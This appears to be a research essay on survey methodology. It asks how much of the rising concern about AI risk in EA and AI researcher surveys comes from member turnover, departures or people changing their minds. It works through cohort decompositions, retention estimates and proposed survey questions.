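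Entry year and tenure add up to the year of the survey, so there is little point in asking for both. Someone who joined in 2018 and answers in 2024 has a tenure of six years. Asking for both in the same wave only provides a check on recall. A 2024 respondent who answers "2018" and "ten years" has probably rounded or misremembered something, while one who answers "2018" and "four years" may have taken two years off.

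### Joining date, time in the community and calendar year

An organiser who has joining dates from several waves may want to know why members' ratings changed. Events in a given year, such as the release of a striking AI system, might affect everybody. Members might also absorb more of the community's views the longer they stay, and people who join later might arrive with different views. The reason matters to anyone who treats rising concern as evidence about AI.

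These explanations are hard to separate because tenure is the survey year minus the entry year. Researchers call this the age-period-cohort problem because it usually involves age, survey year (the period) and birth year (the cohort). Here tenure takes the place of age.

Take an invented community that rates AI risk from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | 2020 wave | 2024 wave |
|---|---|---|
| Joined in 2016 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
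| Joined in 2020 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Joined in 2024 | – | 3.6 |

At least three accounts reproduce every number in the table exactly. Each row below gives the effect on the average rating of one more year:

| Account | Each year in the community | Each calendar year | Each later year of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events worry everyone, and later recruits arrive more worried | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Membership makes people more worried, and later recruits arrive much more worried | +0.05 | 0 | +0.10 |
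| Events worry everyone a lot, but concern wears off with membership | −0.05 | +0.10 | 0 |

If the yearly effects of tenure, calendar year and entry year are a, p and c, an analyst can add any number to a and c and subtract it from p without changing any predicted rating. Infinitely many sets of effects therefore fit the data equally well. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, point out that this is an identification problem in Manski's sense, so larger samples cannot solve it. According to *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, the problem also affects longitudinal studies that cover several cohorts, and it would remain even if researchers observed the whole population.

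The data determine some combinations of a, p and c. Each cohort's average rises by 0.05 a year, so a + p = 0.05. Comparing people with the same tenure in different waves gives a rise of 0.10 a year, so p + c = 0.10. The analyst can also detect departures from a straight line, because the problem affects only the straight-line trends. If there were more waves and every cohort's rating jumped between two of them after years of steady growth, the analyst could attribute the jump to something that happened in that interval.

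### Using assumptions to set bounds

Fosse and Winship recommend combining these known sums with explicit assumptions to see what range of answers remains. *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones* calls their approach the current state of the art and applies it to time spent alone.

In the example, suppose that neither an extra year of membership nor an extra calendar year makes people less worried. Then a and p are both at least zero, and because they add up to 0.05, neither can exceed 0.05. Under these assumptions, the effect of joining a year later must be between 0.05 and 0.10, so later recruits arrive more worried.

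Someone else might assume that concern never grows with tenure and that later recruits are no less worried than earlier ones. Under these assumptions, the calendar-year effect is between 0.05 and 0.10, and the entry-year effect is between 0 and 0.05. Events must then have made people more worried, but later recruits may be no different from earlier ones. Both sets of assumptions fit the data, so we have to choose between them on other grounds. The data can sometimes rule out a set of assumptions. Here, tenure and calendar year cannot both have zero or negative effects, because each cohort's average rose.

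The approach works best where researchers have good independent grounds for their assumptions. Fosse and Winship, for example, apply it to prostate cancer, and it is reasonable to assume that the risk of certain cancers does not fall with age. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) assumes that exclusion rises with age, falls over time and is lower among people born later, and it cites earlier research for each assumption. Similar assumptions about EA members would be harder to defend, because someone's concern about AI might deepen with years of reading and discussion or weaken as the disaster they expected fails to arrive.

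*The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) raises a more basic objection, arguing that it is a mistake to assume that age, period and cohort have separate effects that add up. In EA, the same event might affect newcomers and veterans differently. For example, a new AI system might alarm someone who joined last month but barely affect someone who has expected it for a decade. There would then be no single "effect of 2023" to estimate. This seems quite likely for AI, and if so, reporting how much each cohort's average changed between each pair of waves would be more informative than estimating three overall slopes.

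An analyst who only wants to separate the arrival of new people from change among earlier members can avoid most of this problem, because they don't need to know whether events or longer membership raised a cohort's average.

### Estimating the effect of replacement

In 1989 the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh described methods for estimating how much of a trend comes from one cohort replacing another. A simple version fits a straight-line model in which the average rating depends on the survey year and the respondent's cohort. The survey-year slope, multiplied by the years between waves, gives the change within cohorts. The cohort slope, multiplied by the shift in the average cohort year, gives the change due to replacement.

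Suppose that half of the invented community's members in 2020 had joined in 2016 and half in 2020. By 2024, a quarter of the members are people who joined in 2016, a quarter joined in 2020 and half joined in 2024. The average rating rises from 3.1 to 3.45. Both slopes are 0.05, the waves are four years apart, and the average joining year moves from 2018 to 2021, so

3.45 − 3.1 = 4 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.20 + 0.15

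The method attributes 0.20 of the rise to change within cohorts and 0.15 to replacement. In this example, these equal the remainder and the entry term from the identity, so the 0.20, like the remainder, may include the effect of less worried members leaving.

### Findings from general populations

Sociologists have mostly applied such methods to birth cohorts. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, studied 56 questions from the World Values Survey in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. That survey is also a repeated cross-section, so for each question they compared two models. One predicts answers from birth cohort alone, as if nobody changed their mind after their formative years. The other also lets each cohort's average rise or fall steadily over time.

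The measure is the share of variation in answers that the cohort-only model explains, divided by the share that the fuller model explains. A ratio near 1 means that allowing for change within cohorts explains almost no additional variation. In an artificial example with no change within cohorts, the ratio was 0.98, and in one where all cohorts started from the same view and moved together, it was 0.07. The ratio compares how well the two models explain differences between people's answers, so it is not the fraction of the trend that replacement caused.

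Most answers changed little over the four decades. Attitudes to homosexuality changed a lot in most of the countries. In the United States the ratio for these attitudes was around 0.67, so both cohort replacement and change within cohorts mattered there. Answers about child-rearing and confidence in institutions changed mostly within cohorts.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey also asked 802 people online how hard their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Views on the more sensitive topics tended to change more through replacement. The effect was small, and they found no clear evidence that views on sensitive topics changed more or less overall.

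Panel data support the same conclusion. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey cite 2020 research by Kiley and Vaisey, who found that adults' views on most issues are generally stable over time. Views on gay rights in the United States were an exception, with signs of lasting change among individual adults.

Turnover would account for much of the rise in the EA Survey if views on AI risk changed in the same way as most of these attitudes, but they may well not. People form many of their social values when young, whereas most EA members probably first heard the case for AI risk as students or adults, and they have seen AI change a great deal since. The World Values Survey also contains cases where views within cohorts shifted alongside major events. Confidence in the courts changed in Argentina around the trials of the military dictatorship, and confidence in the armed forces changed in Japan as they were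 restructured. Opinions about AI seem closer to these cases than to opinions about euthanasia. The research on general populations is therefore a good reason to take turnover seriously, but we can't rely on it to estimate the size of the effect in EA.

### Why entry cohorts are different from birth cohorts

People leave a national birth cohort mainly by dying or emigrating, and rarely because of their opinions. So when the average view of people born in 1970 changes, it is usually safe to infer that some of them changed their minds. Even if everyone who died was an opponent, a fifth of the cohort would have to die for deaths alone to raise support from 40% to 50%.

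People leave an EA entry cohort by choice. Someone who joined in 2018 to support malaria charities and now finds that every meeting is about AI has an obvious reason to stop coming. If half of the 2018 cohort leaves, and 30% of the leavers and 50% of the stayers supported prioritising AI, support within the cohort rises from 40% to 50%. That requirement is much less extreme, and it is exactly what happened in World B.

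Change within an entry cohort is therefore weaker evidence of persuasion than change within a birth cohort. An analyst who used Firebaugh's method on the EA Survey could report fairly confidently how much newer members had raised the average, but would need to warn that the figure for change within cohorts includes the effect of departures.

### How precise the cohort averages would be

Deaton's method of following group averages could also use entry cohorts. An analyst would compare the 2018 cohort's average answer in one wave with its average in the next.

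The EA Survey is rather small for tracking entry cohorts across waves. If the roughly 1,850 respondents in 2024 were split evenly into ten cohorts, each would have about 185 people. If 35% of a cohort call AI a top priority, the margin of error is about seven points either way, even with random sampling. The margin for the difference between two waves of this size is about ten points, so an analyst could not rule out chance if a cohort went from 35% to 43%.

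Pooling the earlier cohorts is more promising. Suppose both waves have 1,850 respondents and 60% of those in the second wave had joined before the first. The margin of error for the remainder, S2 − M1, would be about 3.5 points. The organisers could estimate the combined effect of persuasion and departures reasonably well, but they couldn't tell which cohorts it came from. They could recover some of that detail without too much noise by dividing respondents into three or four broad groups, such as people who joined before 2015, between 2015 and 2019, and since 2020.

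These margins cover only sampling error, not changes in which members of a cohort respond.

### AI researchers' answers by time in the field

AI Impacts has published a breakdown of its 2023 answers by seniority. Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The share was lower among people who had spent longer in their field, but it fell much less with the time since they started their PhD:

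| Experience | In current field at least this long | Started PhD at least this long ago |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 54.4% | 58.8% |
| 10 years | 51.4% | 58.5% |
| 20 years | 48.0% | 54.7% |

The rows overlap, since someone with 20 years in the field also counts towards the rows for 5 and 10 years, so differences between separate groups would be larger. For example, if half of the people with at least five years in their field had at least ten, the share among those with five to nine years would be 57.4%, six points above the share for ten years or more.

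Several explanations fit the pattern. Recent entrants may have been more worried from the start, perhaps because AI was already advancing quickly when they began their careers. Researchers may become less worried as they gain experience. Worried researchers may be more likely to stop publishing at the main AI venues, which would leave a calmer group of veterans. Worried veterans may also be less willing than calm ones to answer the survey. A single survey wave cannot show which explanation is right, and several may be true together.

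The pattern may also be partly due to chance. AI Impacts' table doesn't show how many people are in each group, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives group sizes for a similar breakdown of HLMI forecasts. That breakdown includes only 208 of the 1,714 people who answered the question, in four groups of 36 to 65. If the breakdown for extremely bad outcomes includes the same proportion of respondents, it covers about 330 people. If the 20-year group had 50 people, the margin of error for the 48.0% would be about 14 points.

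The answers by PhD date are another reason for caution. People who have spent ten years in their field and people who started a PhD ten years ago should be fairly similar, but their figures are seven points apart. Part of the gap could come from the phrase "current field", because a researcher who moved from computer vision to language models in 2020 might count only the years since then. The share doesn't fall steadily from the overall figure as citation counts rise, either. It was 62.3% among people with at least 100 citations and 56.3% among those with at least 10,000. AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect on these answers, which seems fair.

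Even perfect data on time in the field would not distinguish ESPAI's entrants from its stayers. Someone who has worked in AI for 20 years is an entrant to the survey's 2023 population if they published at its venues in 2022 but not in 2021.

AI Impacts could identify entrants from publication records instead of asking respondents when they joined. It could divide the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML into those who had also published there in 2021 and those who had not. If both groups gave HLMI by 2047 about a 50% chance, newly eligible authors could not have produced the 13-year shift. The remaining explanations would be changed forecasts, departures and differences in who responded.

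### EA members' answers by joining year

In the 2020 EA Survey, respondents' cause preferences were more clearly related to their engagement than to their time in EA. Among people who reported joining in the same year, more engaged respondents gave more support to longtermist causes and less to neartermist ones. Support varied comparatively little with time in EA among people at the same level of engagement.

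A single wave shows only the difference between the entry-year effect and the tenure effect, c − a, so the second finding doesn't rule out that spending longer in EA changes people's priorities. If the difference is zero, the two effects are equal, but they may not be zero. For example, each year in EA might raise a member's rating for AI by 0.05, while each year's recruits arrive with ratings 0.05 higher than the previous year's. Veterans and newcomers would then give the same ratings in any one wave, even though every member's rating was rising.

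Comparing people at the same engagement level can also hide persuasion. Suppose some members become convinced about AI risk, take jobs in AI safety, and move to the highest engagement level. Their change of mind would appear as a difference between engagement levels, and time in EA would seem to have no effect within each level.

The most highly engaged respondents who had joined since 2016 were the one notable exception to the flat pattern. Among them, those who had been in EA longer were visibly less supportive of neartermist causes. The survey team noted that this is roughly what we would see if people who favoured those causes were dropping out, though it would be odd for that to happen only among the most engaged. Members might instead have changed their minds as they became more involved, or the most recent recruits might have arrived with more neartermist views. If later waves showed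 support for these causes falling among the 2020 joiners as their tenure grew, that would count against the last explanation. It would not distinguish changed minds from dropout, because either would lower the cohort's average.

If the survey team published a table of average AI ratings by joining year and survey year, readers could calculate the entry term themselves. The table would also need the number of respondents in each cell, since some of the differences would be mostly noise.

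### What counts as joining

People often get involved in EA or AI safety gradually. Someone might read an article about EA in 2017, attend a local group in 2019, start calling themselves an effective altruist in 2021 and take a job at a safety organisation in 2024. If a survey simply asks when they "joined", any of those years is a reasonable answer. An analyst comparing the 2018 and 2024 waves would class this person as a stayer if they answered 2017, and as an entrant if they gave any later year.

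Separate questions would remove most of the ambiguity:

| Event | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| First contact | "In what year did you first read, watch or attend something about effective altruism?" |
| First identification | "In what year did you first think of yourself as part of the effective altruism community? If you never have, please answer 'never'." |
| First paid work | "In what year did you first receive a salary or grant to work mainly on a cause you associate with effective altruism? If you never have, please answer 'never'." |

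For a survey of the AI safety field, "AI safety" could replace "effective altruism" in the first two questions, and the third could ask about respondents' first salary or grant for AI safety work. The survey should ask about AI safety specifically, not just AI, because an experienced machine-learning researcher may have only recently moved into safety.

The right date for splitting a trend depends on whom the survey covers. The EA Survey also covers casual followers, so using the date people first identified with EA would count many people who were already eligible at the earlier wave as new entrants. For a poll limited to professional safety researchers, the date of first paid work is the natural choice. The date of first contact helps rule out persuasion. If someone was already worried about AI when they first came across EA, the movement can't have persuaded them, whatever year they joined.

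Asking when people began to identify with a movement can mislead, because they may count themselves as members only from the time they came to share its views. In World A, the same 100 people belong throughout and 20 of them become supporters. If those 20 all date their membership from the year they were convinced, the analyst would see 80 earlier members, half of them supporters, and 20 apparent entrants, all supporters. The entry term would be +10 and the remainder +10. Since nobody actually joined, the true figures are 0 and +20, and the analyst would have mistaken half of the persuasion for recruitment.

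A question tied to the previous wave would be less affected by this and easier to answer than a request for an exact year. The next EA Survey could ask, "Were you involved in effective altruism in any way in November 2022, when FTX collapsed?" The 2022 wave opened that month, and many members probably remember whether they were involved then. A follow-up could ask whether they had spent a year or more uninvolved since then, which would identify people who left and came back.

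## Asking about past views and departures

Joining dates cannot show whether survey answers changed because members changed their minds or because people left. To distinguish the two, organisers can ask members what they used to think, or find out who has left and why. The EA Survey's organisers have tried both.

### Members who remember changing causes

In 2018, a reader commenting on *please take the 2018 effective altruism survey* asked for a question about which cause people had preferred when they first got involved in EA. The 2019 survey included one, and respondents could answer "I most prioritized the same cause that I do now" or name a different cause, according to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*.

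Of the 2,513 respondents who identified as effective altruists, 1,944 answered the question, and 42% of those said they had changed causes. Of those who had changed, 57% moved away from global poverty and 11% from climate change. About 54% moved towards the long-term future and the reduction of catastrophic and existential risks.

The 54% is partly an inference from which broad cause the changers picked when they could choose only one. The organisers did not ask where people had moved to. Someone who had switched from nuclear security to AI would therefore count as moving towards the long-term future, although both are long-term causes. The 57% and 54% add up to 111%, so at least 11% of changers, or about one in 20 of everyone who answered, must have moved from global poverty to long-term causes. The true figure is probably much higher, since long-term causes were the most common choice among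 people who had started with global poverty.

Of the respondents who chose the long-term future as their one broad cause, 55% said they had changed causes since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. This is good evidence that many members were persuaded after they joined, and that the movement did not simply recruit people who already cared most about the long term.

The question provides weaker evidence about how many people changed their minds in each direction. Anyone who joined because of AI, came to prefer another cause and then left EA was no longer around to answer. Changes towards the causes the community favours are therefore easier to observe than changes away from them. The question also covered only each person's favourite cause, so it would miss a member who raised their rating for AI from 2 to 4 but still put global poverty first.

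### What a remembered view adds to the algebra

The exit term in the identity, x(S1 − L), equals S1 − M1, the gap between the stayers' views and the whole community's at the first wave. The organisers already have M1 from that wave. They can estimate S1 by asking today's longer-standing members what they thought at the time, and then estimate separately the two terms that joining dates leave combined.

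| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community's support, first wave (M1, recorded) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Stayers' support, first wave (S1, remembered) | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Stayers' support, second wave (S2, recorded) | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Exit term, S1 − M1, in points | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Stayers' term, S2 − S1, in points | +20 | 0 | −10 |

If everyone answers and remembers accurately, an analyst can now tell the three worlds apart without knowing how many people left.

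The 2019 question can't show how much members' changes of view contributed to a rise between 2018 and 2019, because it referred to when each person joined. A member who joined in 2012 and switched to AI in 2014 would count as having changed their view, although their switch could not have affected that rise. Asking about members' views at the time of an earlier wave would avoid this problem.

Any error in the remembered figure moves points from one term to the other. If ten of the 20 people who became supporters in World A believe they always supported the cause, the remembered S1 is 50% instead of 40%. The analyst would then attribute half of the rise to departures, although nobody left.

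There is one direct check on memory in this community. In the 2023–24 supplementary survey, the team asked people to recall how satisfied they had been with EA shortly after FTX collapsed. *Updates on community health survey results* compares these memories with what people had said at the time. On a scale from 1 to 10, the recorded average was 7.4 and the remembered average was 6.9. Across all respondents, current satisfaction was 0.27 points higher than remembered satisfaction, which suggests that satisfaction had risen. But among people whose answers the team could match, it had fallen by 0.41 points, though the uncertainty extends almost to zero.

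The survey team suggests that people may have been thinking of a later low point, when they knew more about the scandal. If so, their memories may have been accurate and the phrase "shortly after" too vague. People probably remember their favourite cause more easily than a satisfaction score, especially if they changed jobs because of it. A change in their rating of AI from 3 to 4 would be much easier to forget.

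### Moss's test for selective departures

David Moss proposed using the recalled changes to check whether people with certain views were dropping out. An analyst would first estimate how many neartermists become longtermists over a given period, then use that to predict how many people who joined in a given year would still be neartermists at a later wave if nobody left. If the later survey finds fewer, neartermists have probably been leaving faster than others.

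Suppose 60 of the 100 people in an entry cohort are neartermists at the first wave, and a fifth of those 60 convert. That leaves 48 neartermists and 52 longtermists, so we would expect a later survey to find 48% neartermists. Instead it finds 40%. If k is the rate at which neartermists stayed, as a fraction of the rate for longtermists, then

48k / (48k + 52) = 0.40

and k is about 0.72. For example, 90% of longtermists and 65% of neartermists might have stayed. The test gives only the ratio, so 50% and 36% would fit equally well.

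The answer depends heavily on the conversion rate:

| Share of neartermists who convert | Expected neartermist share | Neartermists' rate of staying, relative to longtermists' |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 44% |
| 10% | 54% | 57% |
| 20% | 48% | 72% |
| 30% | 42% | 92% |
| 40% | 36% | 119% |

If members forget that they changed their minds, the analyst will underestimate the conversion rate and exaggerate how selectively people left. For example, if the true rate were one in three, conversion alone would explain the whole fall to 40%. If members remember conversions that never happened, the analyst could miss selective departures.

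The conversion rate also comes only from people who stayed. If unconverted neartermists leave faster than converts do, converts will be overrepresented among the remaining people who started out as neartermists. In the example, suppose those remaining people report the one-in-five rate and, for simplicity, that all the converts and original longtermists stay. The figures fit if eight of the 60 neartermists convert and 32 of the other 52 stay. The later survey then reaches 80 people, of whom 32 (40%) are neartermists. Of the 40 who started as neartermists, eight (a fifth) say they converted.

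The true conversion rate was therefore 13%, and neartermists were 62% as likely to stay as the others, not 72%. If converts were a quarter more likely to stay than the original longtermists, these figures would fall to about 11% and 60%.

The departures in this example can also be detected more directly. Half of the 80 remaining people remember starting as neartermists, but 60% of respondents in the first wave were neartermists. This ten-point difference is the exit term, and calculating it doesn't require a conversion rate.

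The example also ignores people who move in the other direction. Some do, judging by the 16% of global poverty supporters in 2019 who said they had changed causes. Including them would raise the expected neartermist share and make departures look more selective. The test also cannot distinguish neartermists who left from those who stayed but stopped filling in the survey. Moss warned of many complexities, and he and his colleagues do not seem to have published a result.

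### How many people leave

Wildeford, in *EA Survey 2018*, brought together three kinds of evidence on how long members stay:

| Method | Share still present | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Matching email addresses | 16% | 2015 to 2017 |
| | 15% | 2015 to 2018 |
| | 27% | 2017 to 2018 |
| Comparing stated joining years | About 60% | Four to five years |
| Giving What We Can's records | About 74% | Five years |

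For the first method, the survey team encrypted the email addresses that some respondents chose to give and looked for the same addresses in later waves. This wrongly counts people as leavers if they changed address, left the box blank the second time or didn't take the survey that year. Wildeford's conclusion treats the 16% as a rate for four to five years, although the waves were two or three years apart.

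The email figures are difficult to reconcile. If the same fraction of continuing members can be matched in every wave and the same share of members leaves each year, the drop from 16% after two years to 15% after three would imply that 94% of members stay each year. The drop from 27% after one year to 15% after three would imply about 75%. Most of the missing people probably just didn't answer with the same address.

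The second method compares the number of people who took the 2014 survey, all of whom had joined by then, with the number of 2018 respondents who said they had joined in 2014 or earlier. About 1,500 people took the 2014 survey, and 885 of the 2018 respondents said they had joined by that year, which suggests 59% retention. This estimate is too high to the extent that some of the 885 had skipped the 2014 survey, and too low to the extent that other early members were still involved in 2018 but didn't answer. These errors cancel only if the two surveys reached the same fraction of early members. True retention was about 45% if the fraction reached in 2018 was a third higher than in 2014, and about 80% if it was a quarter lower.

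The third method uses Giving What We Can's 2014 impact analysis, which found that 1.7% of members left each year and another 4.7% went silent. It put the share who stopped donating at 5.8% a year. If that rate continued for five years, 74% (0.942⁵) would still be donating. Wildeford thinks this is probably an overestimate because it extrapolates from a single year. It also measures donating rather than involvement in the EA community. A person can keep donating for decades without attending an EA meeting, or give up the pledge and still work at an EA organisation.

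In its evaluation for 2020 to 2022, Giving What We Can found that the average pledger's donations held steady or grew over time. Its *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* reversed this conclusion, mainly because the share of pledgers who record significant donations falls over the years. Kaufman (2023), in *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, considers recorded donations a decent proxy for keeping the pledge. But members don't have to record what they give, so some who seem to have stopped are still donating.

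Estimates for small groups vary just as widely. Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, followed up 38 personal contacts from the movement and found that 17 had kept their level of commitment after five years. This test is stricter than staying in the community, since someone who went from devoting most of their life to EA to giving 10% of their income would fail it. Changing causes did not count as drift. Of 69 people who attended an EA retreat in 2014, about ten had dropped out six years later, and most of those who dropped out had been newer and less involved when they attended.

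Estimates of how many people stay involved also depend on how they are tracked. When an analyst matched people mainly by email address, 50% to 70% of those who had engaged with the Centre for Effective Altruism's projects in 2020 appeared again in 2021. A manual search for staff of EA organisations who had attended one of the Centre's online conferences found 95% of them. Staff are unusually committed, which explains some of the difference, but the manual search also found people whom an email match would have missed.

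A reasonable central estimate is that about 60% of the people the EA Survey reaches stay in the community over four to five years, though this could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points. If the other 40% leave and the community's size stays constant, support for a cause would have to rise by more than 40 percentage points before the two averages alone could prove that stayers had become more supportive. On the five-point scale, that is a rise of 1.6 points, such as from 2.4 to 4.0. Even with Giving What We Can's 74% retention, the threshold is 26 percentage points, or about one point on the scale.

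### Whether leavers hold different views

There is some evidence that people who leave hold different views from those who stay. In the 2019 survey, 18% of respondents said their interest in EA had decreased over the past year, and 43% said it had increased. Among those who gave a reason for a decrease, the most common was being too busy (17.7%), followed by differing cause preferences (11.7%). Some wrote that EA had little to offer people who didn't share its mainstream priorities, or that one cause had come to dominate it.

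These respondents were still interested enough to fill in a long questionnaire. The survey misses people who had lost patience altogether, so it may understate how often disagreement about causes drives people away. However, the 11.7% is about 40 people at most, and they had lost some interest, which is not the same as leaving.

The 2019 survey also approached the question indirectly, by asking the roughly 27% of respondents who knew someone who had disengaged from EA to think of one such person who might have been a good fit for the community. The most common explanations for that person's disengagement were a lack of interest in EA's ideas (31%), bad experiences with other members (30%) and a lack of opportunities to put the ideas into practice (28%). *Retention in EA* (West, 2021) reports similar explanations from about 20 people, mostly organisers of local groups, who mentioned being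 unable to contribute, poor cultural fit or personal conflict, major life events, and burnout.

Disagreement about causes is not on West's list of main reasons, but it could explain some of them. A global health specialist who can't find a role in a local group that mostly discusses AI might well say they were unable to contribute.

More recent answers show more clearly which members are unhappy, and perhaps more likely to leave. In the 2023–24 survey, 304 people gave reasons for being dissatisfied with EA. Of these, 22% rated cause prioritisation a very important reason, more than any other category. Most of these complaints were about too much emphasis on AI, existential risk or longtermism, and the rest were mainly about too little attention to animals and global health.

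In 2024, people's plans to stay in EA varied little with how they rated AI. But people who favoured longtermist over neartermist causes in 2022 were more likely to expect to stay, with a correlation of 0.29.

The size of the exit term depends on how many leavers go because of their views. Suppose that 40% of members leave and that stayers give AI an average rating of 3.5. If a tenth of the leavers go because they think AI gets too much attention, and these leavers rate it 2 while the others rate it 3.5 on average, the average among all leavers is 3.35. The exit term is then 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.06 points. If a third of leavers go for that reason, the leavers' average is 3.0 and the exit term is 0.2 points. Selective departure probably contributed to the rise in concern about AI, but without new entrants or persuasion, a large rise would require many members to leave because of their views.

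### Questions worth adding

A few extra questions would provide better estimates than these. Using November 2022 as the date of the earlier wave, the organisers could ask:

| Question | Who answers | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| "In November 2022, how much priority did you think EA should give to reducing risks from AI?" | Current members who were involved then | S1, and so the stayers' and exit terms |
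| "Did you fill in the EA Survey in 2022?" | Current members who were involved then | Response composition |
| "How likely are you to be involved in EA in three years' time?" | All current members | An early, rough indication of the exit term |
| "Are you still involved in EA in any way? If not, in what year did you stop?" | People who took an earlier survey | The share who left, x |
| "In November 2022, how much priority did you think EA should give to reducing risks from AI?" | People who have left since then | Leavers' earlier average, L |

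Questions about earlier views should use the same five-point scale as the current rating, plus an "I don't remember" option. It would also help to put them well away from the question about current views, so that people are less tempted to make the two answers match.

The question about earlier participation helps address nonresponse, which the identity leaves out. Among people who were already members in 2022, the organisers could compare the current ratings of those who answered that year's survey with the current ratings of those who didn't. If those who didn't answer rate AI much lower, the 2022 average was probably too high. This comparison would still miss members who ignore every survey.

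The EA Survey already asks people whether they plan to stay, but their answers seem too optimistic to measure how many will leave. In 2022, 84% of respondents thought they would likely still be involved in three years, and 11% put their chances at about even. If all of the first group and half of the second stayed, retention would be about 90%. Losing 40% of members over four and a half years implies retention of only about 71% after three. The answers are more useful for comparing groups. If people who expect to leave rate AI half a point lower than everyone else, the organisers know that departures may soon raise the average rating.

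A short survey of people who have left would be the most informative addition and the hardest to carry out. The organisers could email past participants who had agreed to further contact, as they did for the 2023–24 survey. People who reached that survey through the email were more satisfied with EA than those who came through other routes, mainly the movement's forum. If a survey of leavers relied on email, its respondents might likewise be mostly people who left on good terms.

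The answers would at least allow a check on the other estimates. If the organisers know the community's earlier average, the stayers' remembered average and the leavers' remembered average, they can calculate the share who left:

x = (S1 − M1) / (S1 − L)

In World B, this is (50 − 40) / (50 − 30), or one half, which is correct. If the same calculation for EA implied that 90% of members had left within two years, the organisers would have good reason to distrust either the memories or the sample of leavers.

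## Following the same people: matched responses and panels

Organisers who have kept a person's answer from an earlier wave don't need to rely on that person's memory. They can subtract the old answer from the new one for people who stayed, and they have a record of what people who left thought before leaving.

### The 2019 recontact study

*Forecasting AI Progress* describes what seems to have been the first attempt to track how the same people's forecasts about AI changed. The team ran two surveys in late 2019. One went to a new group of 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, 289 of whom gave usable forecasts of when machines would match human workers. The other went to all 352 people who had answered the first ESPAI in 2016. Of those, 84 replied, and the team could match usable answers from 49 of them, or 14% of the original group, to their answers from 2016.

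| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in each year's fresh sample | 2058 | 2060 |
| The 49 matched respondents | 2062 | 2076 |

The first date is 2058, not the 2061 that AI Impacts published, because the team recalculated it using a different way of combining forecasts.

The fresh samples alone give the impression that researchers' expectations hardly changed in three years. The matched answers suggest that researchers who had taken part in 2016 became much more sceptical, and that newer authors who forecast earlier dates offset this change in the overall figure. But the evidence that turnover masked a change of mind is weak.

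The 14-year shift was not statistically significant. When the team analysed the two versions of the question separately, the change was significant among people who gave probabilities for set years (p = 0.03) but not among those who gave years for set probabilities (p = 0.86). With 49 people divided between the two versions, the one significant result is weak evidence of a change.

The two groups also answered different questions in 2019. The matched respondents got the original definition of HLMI, which covers every task. The fresh sample got a definition that is easier to meet, under which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That should produce earlier dates. If the fresh sample had answered the original question, its date might have been well after 2060, and the two groups' forecasts might have shifted in the same direction.

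Some of the shift could come from people who gave the same answers in both years. The survey asked how many years away HLMI was, or how likely it was within 10, 20 or 40 years, so anyone who repeated their 2016 numbers in 2019 had made their forecast date more than three years later, perhaps without noticing.

Finally, the people who replied were not quite typical of the 2016 respondents. Only 14% of them had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, and researchers who had studied in Asia tended to expect HLMI sooner. This may be why the matched group started from 2062 instead of 2058. We can't tell from this whether those who didn't reply had changed their forecasts by a different amount.

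The team also asked about nearer milestones, such as an AI system writing a bestselling novel, and the fresh and matched samples again differed. Fresh respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones. Matched respondents showed no significant change overall, and those who gave years for set probabilities named later dates than before (p = 0.041). But each milestone had fewer than ten matched pairs. The wording had also changed, from when a milestone would be feasible to when someone would achieve it and make it public, which should make the dates later in both groups.

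The 2019 study therefore shows how fresh samples and matched respondents could diverge, but not that they did.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Following people is easier when they agree to it at the start than when researchers have to track them down three years later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the US public. 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of participation, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, plans to continue it for at least three years and to repeat earlier questions from the second year onwards.

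The first question it repeated was the one about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panellists divide 100% between the levels of the scale, which gives each person an expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute published these averages for people who answered in both summer 2025 and April or May 2026:

| Average expected level | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
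| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because the same people answered both times, neither turnover nor a change in who responded can explain these rises. Comparing averages from two unlinked surveys could not have ruled out either explanation.

They would also have hidden most of the movement in individual answers. Among participants, 15% raised their answer by more than a point, 11% lowered it by that much, and the other 74% stayed closer to their earlier answer. The institute doesn't make clear whether these percentages include the public as well as the experts and superforecasters.

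The share of matched experts who thought level 8, a "technology of the century", was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Small revisions can change someone's top choice, so this increase can look larger than the 0.20-point change. For example, an expert who moves from 36% on level 7 and 34% on level 8 to the reverse has a new top choice, but their expected level has risen by only 0.02. The two shares also don't show which levels the newcomers to level 8 previously favoured, and some may have moved down from level 9. The institute could show this with a table comparing each person's top choice in the two surveys, which unlinked surveys could not produce.

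The scale measures impact, not danger, so someone who expects AI to end disease and someone who expects it to end humanity could both choose level 10. The impact that superforecasters expected from AI rose the most, yet in the same wave about 70% of them thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. We therefore can't treat the rise as growing concern about AI.

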